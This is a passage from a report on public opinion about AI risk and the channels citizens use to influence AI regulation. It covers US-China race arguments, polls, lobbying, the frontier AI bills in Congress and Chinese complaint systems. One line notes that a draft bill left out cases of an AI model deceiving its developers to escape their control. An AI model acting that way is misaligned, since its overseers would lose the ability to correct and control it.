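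An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could show people the same story about a dangerous model, randomly vary whether its developer is American or Chinese and whether the developer has an office nearby, and ask whom they would write to. If the office mattered more than the nationality, that would suggest critics address companies in their own country mostly because it is convenient.

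### The "what about China" objection

The best-known objection to domestic limits is that they would bind only domestic companies. Chinese developers would overtake American ones and still build the dangerous systems, perhaps a little later, and American voters have no influence over Chinese companies. Americans would have given up their lead without becoming any safer. President Trump has opposed slowing down for this reason. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win". He also said that the United States was leading and wanted to keep it that way.

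How much a pause would cost depends on the size of the lead. If the leading country stops for P months, its remaining lead is

L − sP,

where L is the lead at the start, in months, and s is how many months' worth of progress the rival makes in each month of the pause. Take Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their normal pace (s = 1), a six-month pause would leave American companies one month ahead. With a lead of four months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, they would end up two months behind, and with a lead of 14 months they would still be eight ahead.

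Chinese developers might slow down during the pause, because they learn from American research and products. At half their usual speed, they would gain only three months. But they might also see a chance to win and invest more, and at one and a half times their usual speed they would gain nine months. Many proposed rules would not stop development. A safety standard that slowed American companies by 10%, for example, would set them back about 1.2 months a year. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against mandatory testing.

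If the Americans who told Pew that China was ahead are right, the United States has no lead to give up. American limits on AI would still widen the gap, and critics would have more reason to address Chinese developers.

Nobody knows whether China would use an American slowdown to overtake the United States or would slow down too. If Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI, as Kyle Chan told Congress, they might not insist on racing regardless of the consequences. But they might change their minds if the United States suddenly seemed close to gaining a large lead.

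Domestic limits could also make an international agreement easier to reach. A government can hardly persuade other countries to accept rules that it refuses at home. If it already inspects its own companies, it can also show those countries how inspections work. But a negotiator who has already promised to limit AI has less to offer in return for Chinese limits.

The London marchers designed their demand to avoid this problem. They asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause on condition that every other company paused at the same time, with independent auditors checking that companies and countries kept to a treaty. A chief executive who agrees gives up nothing unless rivals stop too. But every company can make this promise and carry on as before. The promise would help mainly by letting each company know that the others were willing to stop, so Chinese companies would need to make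 it too.

### The argument as a two-country game

A simple game shows which assumption the objection depends on. Two countries, Home and Rival, each decide whether to limit their AI companies or let them race. Both start with 10 points. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 3 points and the other loses 3. If both race, neither gets a lead.

Racing also endangers both countries, so each loses c points if one races and a further d points if both do. Home therefore scores 10 + 3 − c if it races alone and 10 − c − d if both race. The table gives Home's score in each case, with invented numbers.

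| Assumption | c | d | Both limit | Only Home races | Only Rival races | Both race | Home's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is fairly safe | 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 7 | Race, whatever Rival does |
| One racer creates most of the danger | 5 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 | Do the same as Rival |
| Each racer adds a lot of danger | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Limit, whatever Rival does |

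The lead is worth 3. If Rival limits its companies, Home should limit its own if c is greater than 3. If Rival races, Home should limit its companies only if d is greater than 3. People who ask "what about China?" are assuming that Rival will race, so their conclusion depends on d, the extra danger that Home's companies would add.

That depends on how a catastrophe might happen. If each country's AI has an independent 10% chance of causing one, the total risk is 10% with one racer and

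1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

with two. The second racer adds almost as much danger as the first, which favours restraint. But if each has a 90% chance, the risk goes from 90% to 99%, so the second adds far less than the first. Oddly, someone who thinks that any racer would almost certainly destroy humanity has less reason to hold back alone once somebody else is racing. Such a person would have little reason to value a lead, however, and every reason to want both countries to stop.

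If one racer creates most of the danger, Home wants to match Rival's choice but may not know what Rival will choose. Let q be the probability that Rival limits its companies. Home can expect 10q + 2(1 − q) points if it limits its own companies and 8q + 4(1 − q) if it races, so limiting is better when q is above one half. Inspections and credible promises can therefore change Home's best choice without changing how dangerous AI is, because they make Home more confident that Rival will limit its companies.

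Home could also go first. If Rival has the same scores and sees Home's limits before deciding, it gets 10 points for following and 8 for racing, so it follows. But if Rival's leaders think racing is fairly safe, they expect 11 points for racing and will race. Home then gets 2 points, when it could have had 4 by racing too. Whether a domestic limit encourages the other country to follow therefore depends on how dangerous that country's leaders think racing is, which is one reason to care about AI safety research and public debate in China.

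Both countries do better if both limit AI than if both race, even when racing is fairly safe (10 points against 7). But when racing is fairly safe, each would be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need inspections or penalties strong enough to remove the temptation. In reality, companies make many of the decisions, and no government knows the true scores. In the game, both countries are also equally careful, but many people who want America to lead believe that it would handle powerful AI more responsibly than China would, which would make a Chinese lead worse than an American one.

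### What American voters want

In September 2026, Politico commissioned a poll on the danger of AI and the race to develop it. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with 17% choosing "almost certain", 20% calling the risk significant and 26% calling it moderate. On the pace of development, 48% wanted a pause, while 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits.

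People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and those who voted for Donald Trump differed more on whether to pause AI than on how risky it is. Among Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that Harris voters favoured a pause over continuing by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

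Support for slowing down seems to weaken when people consider falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents to the same poll were split on whether falling behind was acceptable if it reduced the risk. Trump voters were especially likely to care about staying ahead of China and other countries.

Respondents may have been more fearful because, in the days before the poll, a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March.

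Surveys with probability samples also found more interest in controlling AI than in beating other countries at it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In Pew's June survey, 43% considered it highly important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. The share was 26% among adults under 30 and 56% among those aged 65 and over.

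People can rate both goals as important, so several pollsters have asked them to choose between the two. The results in the table are hard to compare directly because the pollsters offered such different choices.

| Poll of Americans | Cautious option | Faster option |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
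| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development: 48% | Continue because of the benefits: 31% |
| AI Policy Institute, older poll reported by TIME | Use the US lead to enforce safety limits on every country: 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
| America's New Majority Project, older poll | Limit AI development in the United States: 50% | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible: 33% |

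The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, and the cautious option in its question included both safety and American leadership, which probably made that option more popular. The Fox News question also made caution easy to choose, since few people would say they wanted AI developed carelessly.

America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, asked respondents the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the leader in AI. Support for the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33%, though half still wanted limits. An argument about China can therefore change some minds, at least briefly. However, the poll had no comparison group that heard a different argument, and respondents may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted when they were asked again.

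The polling firm Change Research asked about this trade-off most directly. In its April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. A year earlier, most voters had also told the firm that they wanted to keep America's lead and slow down Chinese AI. Voters would like both safety and an American lead, but most choose safety when they have to pick one.

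Such questions presuppose that strict American rules would help China overtake the United States. They cover only the cases in the two-country game in which Rival races. To learn whether support for strict rules depends on what China does, a pollster would also have to ask about limits that China had also accepted.

### Whether support depends on other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what kind of AI regulation people prefer in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, 14,239 people compared pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or technology companies, and was either national or international. The researchers combined these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

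People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. The other two features each made a difference of only about 3 percentage points. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China it was too weak to rule out chance, although Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general.

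People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two countries with the strongest AI companies: China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. This fits the pattern among protesters fairly well. An American can hope that Congress will deal with OpenAI, but a British person worried about the same company has more reason to want an international agreement, as the London marchers did.

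The experiment did not vary what other countries were doing, so it cannot show whether Americans would accept limits more readily if China had them too. Research on climate policy comes closer to that question. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, reports surveys of people in the United States and 25 other countries. It found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to pressure polluting countries through economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

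If opinion on AI worked the same way, the "what about China" objection would persuade fewer voters than politicians expect. But climate change differs from AI because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, so a country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces the harm. In the game, d would be close to c. Someone who believes that a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe may see much less point in acting alone. The 14-point shift that America's New Majority Project found suggests that views on AI depend somewhat on the rival.

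Researchers could test whether Americans' support for AI regulation depends on what China does. They could tell one randomly chosen group of Americans that China had limited its most powerful AI models, tell another that it had refused, and ask both whether they support the same American AI law. If support were much higher in the first group, news of Chinese safety rules could do more to build American support for regulation than further warnings about the technology.

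## How citizens reach lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Citizens of democracies can tell officials what they think about AI in many ways, but few oblige an official to do anything. Some require a written answer, and a court can order a government to act or to stop. Experiments show that ordinary contact can still change what politicians do, although politicians listen to some people more readily than to others.

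### What officials have to do

| Channel | What it obliges officials to do |
|---|---|
| Letter or call to a member of the US Congress, the UK Parliament or the European Parliament | Nothing, though many offices answer their own constituents |
| Comment on a proposed US federal regulation | Consider it, and respond to significant points |
| Petition to the UK Parliament | The government replies at 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers a debate at 100,000 |
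| European Citizens' Initiative | The Commission replies, with reasons, within about six months of receiving a million valid signatures |
| Lawsuit | A court must rule, if the person has a right to sue |

An American living in one of the 50 states has one member of the House of Representatives and two senators. Their staff usually ask callers for an address, because they give priority to constituents (the people an elected official represents), and then record the topic and the caller's position. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, but the Supreme Court held in 1984 that officials have no duty to listen or respond.

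British MPs are also free to ignore letters, and by convention they take up matters only for their own constituents. Asking the MP to forward the letter to the responsible minister helps, because departments normally answer MPs and the reply puts the government's position in writing.

Most voters in the EU can choose which of several members of the European Parliament to contact. The Parliament can amend or reject a law, but with few exceptions only the European Commission can propose one. Someone who wants a new law therefore has to persuade the Commission, perhaps through their national government.

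A public comment period is a set time when a government accepts written opinions on a draft law or rule. If a US agency ignores significant comments on a regulation, a court can strike the regulation down. The number of comments matters much less than their content. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Comments from businesses also seem to have more influence than comments from others. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules and found that agencies changed their rules to suit business commenters but not others.

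Not every invitation to comment creates these duties. The White House received more than 10,000 responses when it asked for views on its AI plan in 2025, but it did not have to answer them because it was only gathering information. In Britain, more than 11,500 people and organisations responded to a consultation on AI and copyright. Only about 3% backed the government's preferred option, which would have let AI companies train on published work unless the owner opted out. Ministers later backed away from it, but well-known musicians and members of the House of Lords had also campaigned against it.

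A petition to the UK Parliament stays open for six months. If it leads to a debate, a minister has to reply, but the debate cannot change the law. A European Citizens' Initiative asks the Commission to propose a law. Its organisers have 12 months to collect a million signatures, and must reach a minimum number in at least seven countries. That minimum is the country's seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's 720 members. Germany has 96 seats, so its minimum is

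96 × 720 = 69,120,

while Malta, with six seats, needs 4,320. The Commission can still decline to propose anything if it explains why.

Reclaim Your Face, a 2021 initiative against biometric mass surveillance, collected fewer than 100,000 signatures. The AI Act nevertheless restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that the campaigners opposed. They had also lobbied the European Parliament directly, which may have mattered more than the signatures.

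Lawsuits are harder to ignore, but US federal courts require a concrete injury, so fear of a future catastrophe is rarely enough to sue. British courts can overturn a minister's decision but not an Act of Parliament. A lawsuit can also bring a problem to lawmakers' attention. Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her son's death, later testified in the US Senate and supported a California law on companion chatbots that passed in 2025.

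State legislators are often easier to reach than members of Congress. A member of New Hampshire's House represents about 3,500 people, compared with roughly 760,000 for a member of the US House. Local officials may not need much persuading that AI should be regulated. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so. A letter explaining what a town could do may therefore be more useful to them than another warning about AI. Local rules can also influence state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington state.

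### Who gets a hearing

In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Broockman emailed 4,859 state legislators in 44 states to ask for help registering to vote (*Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, 2011). They randomly signed each email "Jake Mueller" or "DeShawn Jackson", names that most Americans would take for those of a white man and a Black man. They also randomly varied whether the email mentioned a party. More than half of the legislators replied. When the email mentioned no party, Jake got a reply about 5 percentage points more often than DeShawn. White legislators of both parties favoured Jake, and minority legislators favoured DeShawn.

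Lee Crawfurd and Ukasha Ramli found a similar gap when they emailed more than 10,000 local councillors in the UK. Reply rates were 6 to 7 percentage points lower for senders with typically Muslim or Jewish names than for those with typically Christian names.

A meeting about policy is much harder to get than a reply to a simple request. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters about a bill. The supporters were all campaign donors, but the researchers randomly varied whether the email called them donors or only constituents. Of the offices told they were donors, 12.5% provided a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others. That is about eight meetings compared with three,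 so donors clearly had an advantage, but its size is uncertain. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

People who can't donate money can still write to lawmakers in their own words. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, asked staff what would influence a lawmaker who had not yet made a firm decision. In *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), about nine in ten said individually written emails would have at least some influence, and about half said the same of identical form emails. Both figures may be too high, since few staff would want to admit that they ignore voters.

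*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) gives better evidence that contact works. In this field experiment, constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan state legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. But the legislators probably heard from few other people about that state bill. A call about an AI bill that companies and campaigners are already fighting over would probably have less effect.

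Letters can also correct mistakes about what voters think. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) surveyed about 100 senior congressional aides and found that they often misjudged their constituents' opinions. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged them more. Few offices are likely to have good polling on AI in their own district, so an aide who mostly meets technology lobbyists could easily underestimate how worried the voters are.

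### Whose opinions predict policy

Experiments like these cannot show how much public opinion matters across many issues. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined that in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether each change happened within four years. Their best-known result is roughly

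chance of adoption = constant + 0.03A + 0.76R + 0.56G,

where A is support among people with average incomes, R is support among affluent people and G is the balance of interest groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the model took affluent people and interest groups into account, the opinions of average citizens made almost no difference.

Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because affluent people usually wanted the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the questions. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's model can underestimate the influence of average citizens, and noted that it explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.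 Gilens and Page replied that the rich have a bigger advantage when the two groups disagree strongly.

The critics did not dispute that American policy is hard to change. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. People who want a new AI law are therefore at a disadvantage compared with people defending existing rules.

Both rich and poor Americans seem more worried that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will be too strict. In a 2025 survey covered by Stanford HAI, 44% of people with incomes of at least $100,000 thought federal regulation would not go far enough, and 29% thought it would go too far. Among people with incomes below $30,000, the figures were 35% and 29%. If Congress fails to regulate AI, lobbying by companies is therefore a more likely reason than opposition from affluent voters.

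### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, the bill needed only a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule it could contain only provisions that were mainly about the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this by rewriting the ban so that states would have to comply if they wanted money from a broadband programme. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

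The lopsided result makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Days earlier, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and proposed deleting the ban. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, its supporters had little reason to defend it in a recorded vote, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

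State officials were among the ban's strongest opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress, partly to defend their own powers. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had a law against AI imitations of musicians that the ban might have overridden. Child-safety groups and other campaigners objected to the compromise and encouraged people to contact senators. Their campaign probably made it harder for Blackburn to accept the compromise, but nobody has measured how many senators it influenced. Large technology companies lobbied for a single national policy, but the ban's opponents had the advantage of defending existing law.

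States were still free to pass their own AI laws, and some did. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, highlighted bills in California, New York and Michigan that would require large developers to publish their plans for managing risk. California enacted its bill, SB 53, in September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December.

In late 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the federal government's opposition to state rules to fears that overregulation would slow AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a reliable national ban still required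 an act of Congress.

### How much AI matters at elections

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, 68% of American adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% said it had done too much, and 1% were unsure. In the 2025 survey covered by Stanford HAI, only 41% said federal regulation would not go far enough, and more than a third were unsure. The 2025 question was about future rules, which are harder to judge, but the difference suggests that some support for regulation is not very firm.

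Even people who want AI regulation may care more about other issues. In an October poll, shortly before the midterm elections, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, while eight in ten said this of the cost of living and seven in ten of ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

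Data centres were a more prominent issue. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to building them locally rose from 49% to 61% between early 2026 and the summer, while the share who wanted more AI regulation barely changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important one. Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still mainly voted for Republican candidates. The issue may therefore not have changed many votes, and people can object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without worrying about catastrophic AI risk.

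Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to choose. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. In an October poll, 26% of adults trusted Democrats more, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither party, the highest share trusting neither on any of the poll's 13 issues (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026).

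AI also affected the campaign through political spending. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes candidates who favour strict state AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is separate from the British polling firm Public First. Candidates may therefore have to think about AI even if few voters mention it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says spending is likely to be much higher in 2028.

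### The frontier AI bills

The frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 grew partly out of another attempt to restrict state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It contained safety rules for frontier developers but would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it blocked state laws.

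The draft was stricter than state law in some ways and weaker in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have required developers to report some safety incidents even if nobody had been harmed. But the draft's definition of a safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developers to escape their control, which the state laws cover.

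In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December, Trahan had revised it so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor.

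Criticism from safety groups and policy researchers probably had a more direct effect on this retreat than public opinion did. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. The poll shows no great popular demand for state control, though someone can want federal leadership and still object to blocking state laws before strong federal rules exist.

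Party leaders had at least as much control over what happened next. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none had reached the House floor. That week, Representative Lori Trahan announced an appeal to House leaders from members of both parties (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

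US House leaders largely decide which bills get a vote. Members can force a vote with a discharge petition, but this normally needs 218 signatures, a majority of the House. Constituents whose representative already supports an AI bill could ask them to sign a petition or press the leaders for a vote.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

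| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main condition for release | Government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards |
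| Republican backers | One (Maloy) | None | None |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight. These powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time given how quickly models are improving.

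Politicians of both parties now describe AI safeguards as something voters want. Trahan has argued that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them, while the Republican representative Nathaniel Moran wants safeguards that still let America move fast. Public worry probably encouraged the sponsors, but other events did too. Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks alarmed officials. By December, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were also calling for standards to keep people in control of AI, although Brockman had helped fund the campaign against strict state rules.

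The Trump administration had also begun to act without a new law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect a formal version of the approval system the administration was already using. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies may therefore face some of these requirements even if Congress passes nothing.

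The bills have very little time left, because any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and will need either President Trump's acceptance or the two-thirds majorities required to override his veto. When a bill is reintroduced, constituents can ask their representative and senators to co-sponsor it, and can easily check whether they did because Congress publishes the names of co-sponsors.

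## How citizens raise concerns in China

People in China have many ways to complain to the government, and officials answer surprisingly often. Most of these channels lead to local officials, who can fix a problem with a benefit payment but do not write the rules on AI. A few new national rules followed a public outcry, but companies, ministries and scientists seem to have had more influence on their content.

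### Rights and channels

Article 41 of the constitution gives citizens the right to criticise any state body or official and to make suggestions. They can also report officials who break the law or neglect their duties, and nobody may suppress such complaints or retaliate. But Article 51 forbids people to use their rights to harm the interests of the state or society, a limit that officials can interpret broadly. Courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution, so these rights depend on more specific rules and on how willing officials are to follow them.

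Every level of government has petition offices, known as *xinfang* ("letters and visits"). Under regulations from 2022, officials normally have 60 days after accepting a petition to deal with it, and an unhappy petitioner can ask for two further reviews. Officials must study suggestions and adopt those they consider sound and workable. No more than five people may present a shared complaint in person.

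Petitioning rarely resolves difficult cases. In 2004 the scholar Yu Jianrong surveyed people who had gone to Beijing to petition, and found that about two in a thousand had got their problem solved. Most people make that journey only after local officials have turned them down, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary complaints. Local governments have also sent staff to intercept petitioners on the way, because complaints that reached Beijing counted against the local government.

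The 12345 hotline is easier to use. In 2021 the central government told local governments to merge most of their other hotlines into it. Beijing ranks its districts by how many complaints they resolve and how satisfied callers are, which gives officials a strong reason to act. A resident could use the hotline to report a gym that insists on scanning members' faces. People can also write to provincial and city leaders on a message board run by the People's Daily website, or to their mayor through a local government website.

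The National People's Congress (NPC) has nearly 3,000 deputies, most of them chosen by provincial congresses. Voters directly elect deputies only at county and township level. An NPC deputy can make suggestions, which the responsible agency has to answer, and 30 deputies together can propose a bill. In 2025 Lei Jun, a deputy who founded the electronics company Xiaomi, called for rules against the misuse of AI to copy faces and voices. A citizen worried about AI would first have to find a deputy willing to raise the concern.

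Deputies take up some public concerns. The political scientist Rory Truex compared their proposals with citizens' preferences and found that the two matched fairly well on everyday subjects such as health care and roads, but that deputies avoided democratic reform. Deputies are probably willing to raise AI scams, but probably not the state's own use of facial recognition.

Citizens can sue a company, and they can sue a government agency over a particular decision, but they cannot ask a court to overturn a law or a rule made by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Prosecutors can also sue on the public's behalf, including over the misuse of personal data. In November 2026 the NPC's Standing Committee, which passes most laws between the annual sessions, adopted a law on these suits, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Citizens can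 report a problem to prosecutors, who decide whether to sue.

### Which requests get an answer

Researchers have tested some of these channels by sending requests from invented citizens. In one of the largest experiments, Chen, Pan and Xu posted a request on the official web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties (*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, 2016). The writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and had a sick mother and a son at school to support. He asked for help getting a basic welfare payment that the local residents' committee had refused them.

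The researchers sent all the counties the same story but randomly added one line to some of the posts. In one version, the writer mentioned neighbours with the same problem and hinted that they might act together. In another, he threatened to report the matter to higher officials, and in a third, he described himself as a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

| Extra line in the post | Counties that replied (%) | Counties that replied publicly (%) |
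|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 21 |
| Hint of collective action | 42 | just over 31 |
| Threat to report to higher officials | 40 | 26 |
| Loyal Party member | 36 | 25 |

Each increase in the overall reply rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Both threats therefore clearly helped, but the experiment cannot show which worked better, and the effect of Party loyalty could be due to chance. Only the hint of collective action clearly increased public replies, perhaps because officials wanted the writer's neighbours to see that the government was dealing with the problem.

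County officials have reason to fear both threats, because protests can damage their careers and so can complaints that make them look incompetent to their superiors. Neither threat depends on elections, although protesting could be risky for a real person.

For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters in 2012 and 2013 through the "Mayor's Mailbox" found on most city government websites. The letters asked about welfare payments, the minimum wage, business taxes and how to start a company. The mayors' offices gave a helpful answer to 43% of them. Letters presented as coming from migrant workers did about as well as those from recent graduates, so the offices do not seem to have favoured people of higher status.

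That rate is close to those found in democracies. In Butler and Broockman's American experiment, 57% of state legislators replied to a question about registering to vote, and in a South African study, 22% of local councillors answered a question about infrastructure. But a Chinese mayor's office serves nearly four million people on average and can draw on a large bureaucracy, whereas many American state legislators have few staff. *Street-Level Responsiveness of City Governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2021) provides a better comparison. Researchers asked more than 6,000 mayors' offices how to start a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36 to 37% of the requests, and American cities answered 22%.

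Distelhorst and Hou found better service in cities with more industry and services and in cities that had seen more strikes. Richer local governments were not more helpful once these factors were taken into account. They argue that the government wants to know what people are unhappy about and will stop hearing from them if it never answers. The results fit this explanation, but the study only observed existing differences between cities, so something else about cities with many strikes may have made their officials more responsive.

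### From a local complaint to national AI policy

All of these experiments measured whether officials would explain an existing procedure, which is much easier than changing a policy. Distelhorst and Hou cite an American study in which members of Congress answered 52% of requests for help with an immigration problem but only 38% of questions about their position on immigration. Among state legislators the figures were 51% and 19%. A Chinese mayor's office would probably also answer letters about whether the state should limit frontier AI less often than questions about procedure. If it did answer, it could only pass the letter on.

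The replies would have told the invented family how to apply for welfare, but the experiments could not show whether a real family would have received any money. The letters to mayors are also more than a decade old, and local governments have reorganised their hotlines since then.

Local complaints can still reach national leaders if enough people make them. According to Chen and colleagues, staff who run county forums typically send regular summaries of complaints to the county's leaders. If thousands of people reported scams that used cloned voices, the problem would probably appear in these summaries and eventually reach Beijing, but a single letter about human extinction probably would not. These channels therefore suit everyday harms, which lead many victims to make similar complaints, much better than catastrophic AI risk, which has had no victims so far.

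### Comments on draft laws and rules

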